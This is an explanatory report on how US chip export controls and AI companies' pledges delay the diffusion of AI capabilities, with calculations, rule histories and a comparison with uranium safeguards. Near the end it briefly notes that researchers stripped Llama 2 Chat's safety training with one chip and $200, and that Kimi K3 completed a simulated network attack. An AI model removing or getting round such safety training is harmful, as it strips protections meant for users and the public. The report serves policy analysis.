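# How much delay chip export controls and voluntary company pledges put on the spread of AI capabilities

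## What is being delayed and how a delay is judged

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to build and run large AI models. AI companies have separately promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to secure them, and in some cases to hold them back. Among the many reasons for these measures, governments and companies both cite the aim of delaying when other countries, other companies and the general public reach the capabilities of the leading developers.

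In policy writing, "diffusion" means the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, and "the frontier" means the most capable models at a given date. It is hard to estimate how many months a measure delays diffusion, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Any estimate starts from how companies make and run models, since that determines what export controls and company pledges can affect.

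### How a model is trained and run

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. They determine how strongly the model's simple calculating units act on one another, and hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with more specialised examples and with rewards for good answers.

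Compute is the general word for the amount of calculation available for this work. Researchers count the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one operation on decimal numbers. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has figures that allow a rough calculation. The model has one trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at any moment, and Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token:

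6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A single H100, a widely used chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, might sustain 400 trillion operations a second in training. At that rate, it would need about 236 years to complete a training run of roughly 3 trillion trillion operations. Two thousand H100s would need six weeks if the work divides evenly among them. A developer with only one thousand has to train for twelve weeks, train a smaller model, or find a method that needs fewer operations.

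Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* (2026), its announcement of a larger successor to K2, that changes in design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as it had been with K2. How far such gains can replace chips is one of the main disputes about export controls. David Feith, who argues for the controls in a text on the Hudson Institute's website, expects compute to be the decisive factor, because a developer needs it to train larger models, run more experiments and serve customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) puts more weight on efficient algorithms and better model design. Both views can be right, because a better method lets a follower do more with its chips but closes the gap only to the extent that the leader, who has more chips, does not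 use the same method.

Running a finished model, called inference, also takes chips. Each answer needs little calculation compared with training, but the total grows with the number of users. It has grown further with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Inference also needs a lot of memory. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The active weights keep changing, so the operator normally keeps all 2.8 trillion in the chips' fast memory. The weights alone take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill about twenty H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to run the model efficiently.

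One such installation can serve many customers at once, but demand can still exceed capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions four days after it launched K3 in July 2026. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributes the pause to surging demand and a shortage of compute. A developer can therefore have a strong model and still lack the chips to offer it widely. Anyone who claims that chip controls delay "Chinese AI" has to specify whether they delay the first good model, its use by millions of people, or both.

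### Why a model can be copied and a chip cannot

A model's weights are a computer file. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, stay on computers the developer controls, and customers only send requests and receive answers. If a thief copies the file, or the developer publishes it, no one can recall the copies. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and a one-gigabit connection can download the whole file in about three and a half hours. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already selling access to the model through one marketplace, OpenRouter, when the weights were published.

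Even when a stronger model's weights are closed, a developer can also cheaply pick up some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who fine-tuned a highly capable model with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps followers catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier.

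Chips, unlike model weights, cannot be downloaded. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) explains that the most advanced chips come from factories that use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. One Dutch company, ASML, makes these machines, and each costs more than $100 million. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make compute practical to govern. Large installations are easy to detect because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw up to dozens of megawatts of power. Sellers can also exclude buyers, officials can count chips and rate their performance, and few companies make them. Model weights that are already public have none of these properties.

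### The two kinds of measure and their targets

Export controls on chips are legally binding. The US Commerce Department decides which chips need a licence for which buyers, and sellers who ignore the rules risk penalties. The controls restrict a follower's supplies before its model exists, whereas company pledges cover models that the leader has built or is about to build. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments remain voluntary, so a company that breaks one may damage its reputation but generally breaks no law.

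The distinction between the two is not always clear. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government applied export controls to models themselves in June 2026, requiring Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

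The chip rules mainly target Chinese developers, from start-ups such as Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek to large firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips by January 2026. It equates that many chips with the compute of one laboratory the size of OpenAI.

Pledges are aimed at a wider group, including criminals and anyone else in any country who might misuse a powerful model. Open-weight releases connect the two groups, because once a Chinese developer publishes a strong model, the chip rules no longer protect against any user who can rent a few dozen chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten.

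Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that it delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software can do neither. A single figure for the delay would hide this difference, so Commey's mathematical model gives each group its own waiting time. With starting values chosen for illustration, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years.

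### Denial, lag and delay

Denial means that the follower never gets the capability, which is a hard standard to meet. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM. The American Action Forum concludes in *Beyond Chips* that these controls delayed their adversaries' technology but did not prevent them from acquiring it. Similarly, a rule may block a particular shipment of chips, but the buyer may still produce its model some months later using chips from elsewhere.

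A lag is the number of months between the first model at a given level of capability and a follower's first model at that level. Analysts can estimate it from test results. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model. In July 2026, Kimi K3 reached a score that an OpenAI model had first passed in March, a lag of a little over four months. Given the margin of error of K3's score, the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

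A delay is the part of the lag that a measure caused, and no test measures it. Followers may also trail leaders because they started later or have less money or less experienced staff. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind and attributed the compute shortage of Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, to both American export controls and limited capital. Lifting the controls would not remove the shortage of capital.

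Suppose a leader reaches some capability in January and a follower, working under a chip rule, reaches it in August. An assessor studies the follower's budget, staff and earlier record and concludes that it would have reached the capability in June with unrestricted access to chips.

| | Leader reaches the level | Follower reaches the level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule (observed) | January | August | 7 months |
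| Without the rule (estimated) | January | June | 5 months |

The rule accounts for two months of the seven-month lag, and the other five would have occurred without it. If the assessor had judged that the follower would have caught up in April without the rule, the estimated delay would be four months. An estimate of August would make the delay zero, even though the observed lag would be the same. The estimated delay could even be negative if scarcity pushed the follower to find efficiencies that it would otherwise have neglected.

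Pledges make it harder to choose the date from which to measure a lag. Suppose the leader finishes its model in January but keeps a promise to withhold it until April, and the follower still catches up in August. The lag is seven months from completion but only four from public release, even though the follower has not sped up. A safer way to measure a pledge's effect is to compare when each group gets the capability with the pledge and when it would have without it.

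The estimated delay then depends on what would have happened without the measure, and the usual substitutes for that estimate are weak. One is the follower's own schedule. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These are among the most direct statements of delay from inside Chinese companies, but they come from unnamed people, software schedules can slip without government action, and the Moonshot figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off. The reported causes are also mixed, since one source attributed Z.AI's delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation and expected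 the chip restrictions to add to it.

A more careful approach is to estimate separately how chipmaking, model quality and deployment would have developed without the controls. The AI Frontiers commentary did this in July 2025. It argued that China's leading chipmaker would have bought its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and might by now be the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. It found that the controls had little effect on the quality of Chinese models but may have affected how widely Chinese companies could offer them. The commentary predates the tighter supply of late 2026, when Tencent said that its next model would be late. An analyst in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributed that delay to the American controls.

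Without the restrictions, the leader's date may also be different. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast stacked memory in short supply. The Institute for Progress calculates that if memory makers cannot expand output, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Supplying the follower would then leave the leader with fewer chips, and both dates in the lower row of the table would change.

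Finally, the delay from closing one route depends on how many others stay open. Commey's model assumes each route to a capability has a constant monthly chance of success, independent of the other routes. If two routes would each take twelve months on average, a follower who pursues both waits six months on average, and closing one adds six months. With four such routes, the average wait is three months, and closing one adds only one month. Real routes are neither equal nor independent, but the same rule still delays a follower less when the follower has more alternatives.

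### The questions an assessor asks

Answering seven questions gives an estimate of how many months of delay a measure causes. The answers to the first four give the size of the shortage, and the answer to the fifth converts that shortage into time.

1. What is forbidden? A rule on the sale of chips may leave their rental abroad untouched, and a pledge to test a model is no promise to withhold it.
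2. Can anyone guard it physically? *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip rules assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries and block access through cloud services. The rules themselves provide none of these abilities.
3. How much gets through? Smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed sales all reduce the shortage.
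4. How much does the follower's own industry make? Here the quality of the chips counts as well as their number.
5. What does the remaining shortage cost in months? The answer depends on how far better methods and distillation can stand in for compute, and on whether the follower spends its scarce chips on training or on customers.
6. What lag do tests show, and how much of it would exist anyway? This is a check on the fifth answer. If the calculated delay exceeds the whole observed lag, either the calculation is wrong or the follower would have been ahead without the rule.
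7. Who is outside the pledge? One capable developer that has promised nothing and publishes its weights can end the wait for everyone with enough chips to run them, even if all the other companies keep their word.

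## What the US chip rules forbid, from 2022 to 2026

American chip rules usually require a licence for sales rather than banning them outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, publishes most of them in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

Whether a rule restricts a sale depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The rule's review policy governs how officials treat applications for permission. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse almost all applications, while under "case-by-case review" they may approve them. The rules also cover chips made outside the United States, because BIS claims authority under the foreign direct product rule over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia therefore needs permission even to ship a restricted chip straight from a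 factory in Taiwan to a customer in China.

### How BIS measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 on the control list, for chips that met two conditions at once. One condition concerned speed of calculation, which BIS has called total processing performance (TPP) since 2023:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

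The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying speed by it puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800, the limit BIS chose. If a chip scores differently in different formats, its highest score counts. The score leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

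Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs about 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is 4% above the limit. The same calculation gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 for the H100. The H200 has larger and faster memory but the same processor, so its TPP is the same.

The other condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and slow links leave them idle. Nvidia reduced the main links of the A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold this version in China as the A800. It also slowed the links of the H100 and sold that version there as the H800. Both versions calculated as fast as the originals and could be exported without a licence.

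BIS removed the condition on links in October 2023. From then on a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a data-centre chip under the rule, and the A800 and H800 lost their exemption. A buyer could still have combined many smaller chips, each below 4,800. To prevent that, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The strictest category, 3A090.a, now covers chips with either

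- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A milder category, 3A090.b, covers chips with either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For the milder category, the 2023 rule let exporters notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. The rule exempted chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, such as the chips in ordinary gaming computers.

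An A100 cut in half would still fall into the strictest category because of its density. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, but with 413 square millimetres of silicon its density would be 6.0, the same as the whole chip's. To avoid the rules, a designer has to spread modest computing power over a large piece of silicon. Nvidia did this with the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2.

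The following table applies the two versions of the rule to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Main links, GB per second | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
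| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

Manufacturers can design chips to stay within any numerical threshold. The 2023 version at least made this wasteful, since the H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 and delivers 15% of its TPP. But neither measure accounts for memory. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3,350. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model can produce answers, so a chip that was poor for training could still be good for serving customers.

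### Who counts as a Chinese buyer

The 2022 rule applied to shipments to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to Macau in January 2023. Press reports then described Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and ran data centres abroad. From 17 November 2023, BIS therefore required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, wherever the company operated. The requirement also covered companies whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. BIS also began requiring licences for sales to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China, though it presumed approval for most buyers there.

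Such a test works only if the seller knows who owns the buyer. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Three weeks after BIS tightened the rules in 2023, a newly incorporated Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with Alibaba as its main customer. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Investigators have not yet determined whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company or that it was diverting chips.

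A Chinese company can also buy chips inside the United States, where a sale is not an export. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, but chip sellers could supply Aivres without a licence.

### Memory, chipmaking machines and time to stockpile

A follower that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled chipmaking equipment since October 2022. It revised those controls a year later in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines, so the American rules alone would leave large gaps. The Dutch and Japanese governments control these machines under their own laws, and Washington cannot amend those controls. The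 Netherlands has not let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China since 2019. From September 2023 it also required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the next best kind, and a year later it added two older models. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering this memory, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. The rule covered memory with a data rate above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. It applied to memory sold separately, while memory already packaged with a processor came under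 the rule for the finished chip. A Chinese chipmaker therefore could not buy the memory, but an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of it could still enter China. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also widened American authority over foreign-made equipment, but it exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

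Chinese designers could also have a foreign factory make their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed this. It requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category, unless the rule allows them to show otherwise, for example because a trusted designer designed it.

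Any gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it gives buyers time to stockpile. Companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for longer transitions, and it replied in 2023 that delaying the first rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and hoard supercomputer parts. It still allowed a month before most of the October 2023 rule took effect, though Nvidia disclosed that the government had cut this to six days for the company's most powerful data-centre chips. The December 2024 rules took effect at once, but according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of them.

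A stockpile postpones the shortage, and with it any delay the rule causes. An assessor should treat the shortage as starting when stocks run down, which may be many months after the rule appears.

### The diffusion framework and its withdrawal

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended chip licensing to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and a short list of close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could obtain chips for use in those countries almost freely. License applications for Macau and countries under an arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries each had a default ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Companies that BIS had approved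 in advance could exceed that ceiling.

The framework also governed where companies installed their chips. According to the regulation text on CustomsMobile, an approved company from the favoured group could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group. JD Supra reports that some buyers had to sign a certificate promising not to pass chips on to other countries or rent them out there. BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export for shipments above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

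The same document added the weights of some AI models to the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry excluded open-weight models and covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, roughly thirty times the estimate for Kimi K2's training.

None of this had any practical effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, but days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally removed the framework, including the entry for weights, only in November 2026. By then the government had used export controls against two Anthropic models, so a model may still face export controls without an entry on the list.

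The withdrawal also weakened a rule that BIS meant to keep. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the framework had moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips from one section of the regulations to another. Once BIS stopped enforcing the framework, companies asked whether the test still applied. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence, and dated the requirement to November 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had meanwhile bought Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, without a licence.

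### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

The H20 remained outside the published thresholds, so in April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the chip now needed a licence for export to China. Such a notice binds the company that receives it and does not appear in the Federal Register. This one covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, which TPP does not measure. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. In August, the two sides agreed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

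In a larger reversal, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell series, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

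An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese recipient has to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote users, and the applicant has to list any remote users from China and seven other places.
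- Military users and uses remain off limits.

Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China and so incur a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The administration introduced the tariff alongside the export rule, and both use the same performance thresholds (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

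The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company may therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip.

Some of these promises are hard to check. Tang and Tran argue that officials will struggle to verify who uses a chip once it is in China, because its owner can redirect it and shell companies can hide the beneficiary. The promise about American orders also looks hard to keep if the Institute for Progress is right that using memory for H200s leaves less for newer chips. A licence does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing has been approving imports selectively and reportedly making some of them conditional on purchases of Chinese chips.

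Because of these reversals, the strictness of the controls has varied since 2022. In 2023, the best Nvidia chip that a company in China could legally buy was the H800, with a TPP of 15,824. The maximum later fell to 2,368 with the H20, and for about four months in 2025 even the H20 was unavailable. Since January 2026 the maximum has been back at 15,824 for buyers who obtain a licence, although American companies have moved on to faster chips. Anyone who assumes that the shortage was equally severe throughout will overestimate its severity in 2023 and probably in 2026.

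### Rented chips and five more countries

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent it from a data centre in another country. Tang and Tran called renting the path of least resistance. BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. BIS said the text came from the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre when the supplier knows that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. Officials review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across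 all the chips that the data centre makes available to such companies. In H100s or H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve them and are above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

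The threshold is low for a frontier developer but still allows substantial work. At the rate assumed earlier for Kimi K2, 758 H100s could complete that model's pre-training in about sixteen weeks. Running a finished model is easier still, because unconnected installations can serve separate customers. Months before the rule appeared, Tang and Tran warned that users could spread work over many small rentals. Members of their working group thought that if a job could run on ten clusters, a monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the scale it was meant to catch.

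The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people online. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption relies on the data centre's operator knowing what its customer uses them for.

The other main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. This partly fixes the weakness in the headquarters test. A shell company in Singapore can no longer avoid a licence application by presenting itself as Singaporean, but one in a country not on the list could still do so. BIS can add countries to the list. It also reduced the ways a factory can overcome the presumption against an unapproved chip designer.

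Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS may revise the text afterwards. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main points of dispute. They also think some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals are open to challenge.

### Bills before Congress

BIS can change most of these rules on its own, and several bills would limit that freedom or extend its powers. The MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act were not yet law on 5 December 2026, when McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass them and a third measure by the end of the year.

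The pending MATCH Act would ban exports of all ASML immersion machines to China, including the older models that Dutch licensing still allows in some cases. The ban would depend on Dutch cooperation or on American pressure over foreign-made goods. The Chip Security Act, also pending, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, so that shipping paperwork would no longer be the only evidence of where they went.

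A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over cloud computing. The House of Representatives had passed it by February 2026. BIS did not need this authority to cover data centres abroad in the November rule, because it could attach the restriction to the chips when they were exported. A data centre inside the United States exports nothing when it rents to a Chinese customer, and Tang and Tran report that the law is less clear in that case.

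The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. During that time, BIS could not allow those sales by changing its review policy, as it did for the H200.

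## Whether computing power can be guarded like enriched uranium

Chip controls follow a strategy that governments first used to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which is to guard an ingredient that is hard to make and easy to count. For an atomic bomb, that ingredient is enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors monitor both in much the same way. Controls could hold an AI capability back for decades if chips resemble uranium closely enough, but they can only delay its spread if developers who are catching up need fewer chips every year for the same result.

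### Why uranium is a chokepoint

Only about 0.71% of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to a World Nuclear Transport Institute glossary. This is the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors, and typically to about 90% for a bomb. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically and differ in weight by little more than 1%, so a plant has to pass uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which shifts the mixture slightly.

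Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the total value of the product and the waste, minus that of the starting material. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making 28 kilograms of 90% uranium takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 units of separative work. An early centrifuge of the kind Iran installed performs roughly one unit a year at best, so a plant would have to run more than 5,000 of them for a year.

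Those 28 kilograms contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "significant quantity". The IAEA, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, defines the term as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Its table, available on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, lists 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 8 kilograms for plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common reading of the term as enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb.

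Some experts consider 25 kilograms far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to cut the figure by a factor of about eight, since a skilled designer needs less material. But physics limits how little material a weapon can use, and the amount a given design needs does not fall from year to year.

Guarding uranium is largely bookkeeping. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh the material, identify it by its radiation, seal containers and compare the results with the operator's records. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's checks reach almost every country. Weapons-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, mainly in some research reactors and in making medical isotopes, so a state that accumulates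 it has to explain why.

Reactor fuel is a weak point in uranium controls because most of the enrichment work comes early. By the formula above, enriching uranium to 5% takes about two-thirds of the separative work that a bomb requires, and enriching it to 20% takes almost nine-tenths. Inspectors therefore estimate a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

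The system has also failed outright. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, and Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004. It bought many of the components from ordinary industrial suppliers. The buyers still faced years of industrial work. Libya bought centrifuges and a weapon design but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

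### Where the comparison fails

An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors, gives the fullest account of the analogy. Factories turn raw materials into chips on which a developer trains a model, much as miners and processors turn ore into uranium that a plant can enrich. Sastry and his co-authors point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the machine in which the process happens. The trained model is the counterpart of the enriched uranium.

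The analogy with enriched uranium is weakest for model weights, because anyone who has them can copy them, while nobody can duplicate a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, as in Libya, but a person of moderate expertise can use published weights and skip the training run. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a serious threat to any non-proliferation regime based on compute, and want strong protection for weights as well.

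A few dozen chips can run a model that took many thousands to train. An inspector who watches only the largest data centres could therefore notice the training run but miss everyone who later runs a copy. Modifying a model can take even fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one chip and $200.

Large stocks of chips are also a poor sign of intent. Companies buy AI chips by the million for search, advertising, customer service and other ordinary business, and the same chip can run these services one week and train a model the next. An official who finds 10,000 chips in a warehouse learns much less about the owner's intent than one who finds 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Chips are also harder to catch at a border because they give off no radiation for port detectors to pick up.

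Some dangerous abilities may never need a large computing cluster to develop. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as a general model such as GPT-4. Controls on very large training runs would miss a harmful specialised model trained with that little computation.

### How fast the requirement shrinks

Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Suppose the developer achieves 40% of that on average for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

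5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 16,000 chips

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is within the range of published estimates. The same capability then takes a third as many chips as it did the year before. Meanwhile, the leaders train larger models. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. The table is based on that growth continuing, and it measures compute by the number of H100s needed to supply it in 90 days.

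| Years after the first run | Chips for the same capability | Chips for a new frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 256,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,000,000 |

After three years, reaching the original capability takes fewer than about 758 H100s, the number at which the November 2026 rule on rentals begins to require a licence. If uranium behaved the same way, a bomb that took 25 kilograms at the start would take about 8 kilograms after one year and less than one kilogram after three.

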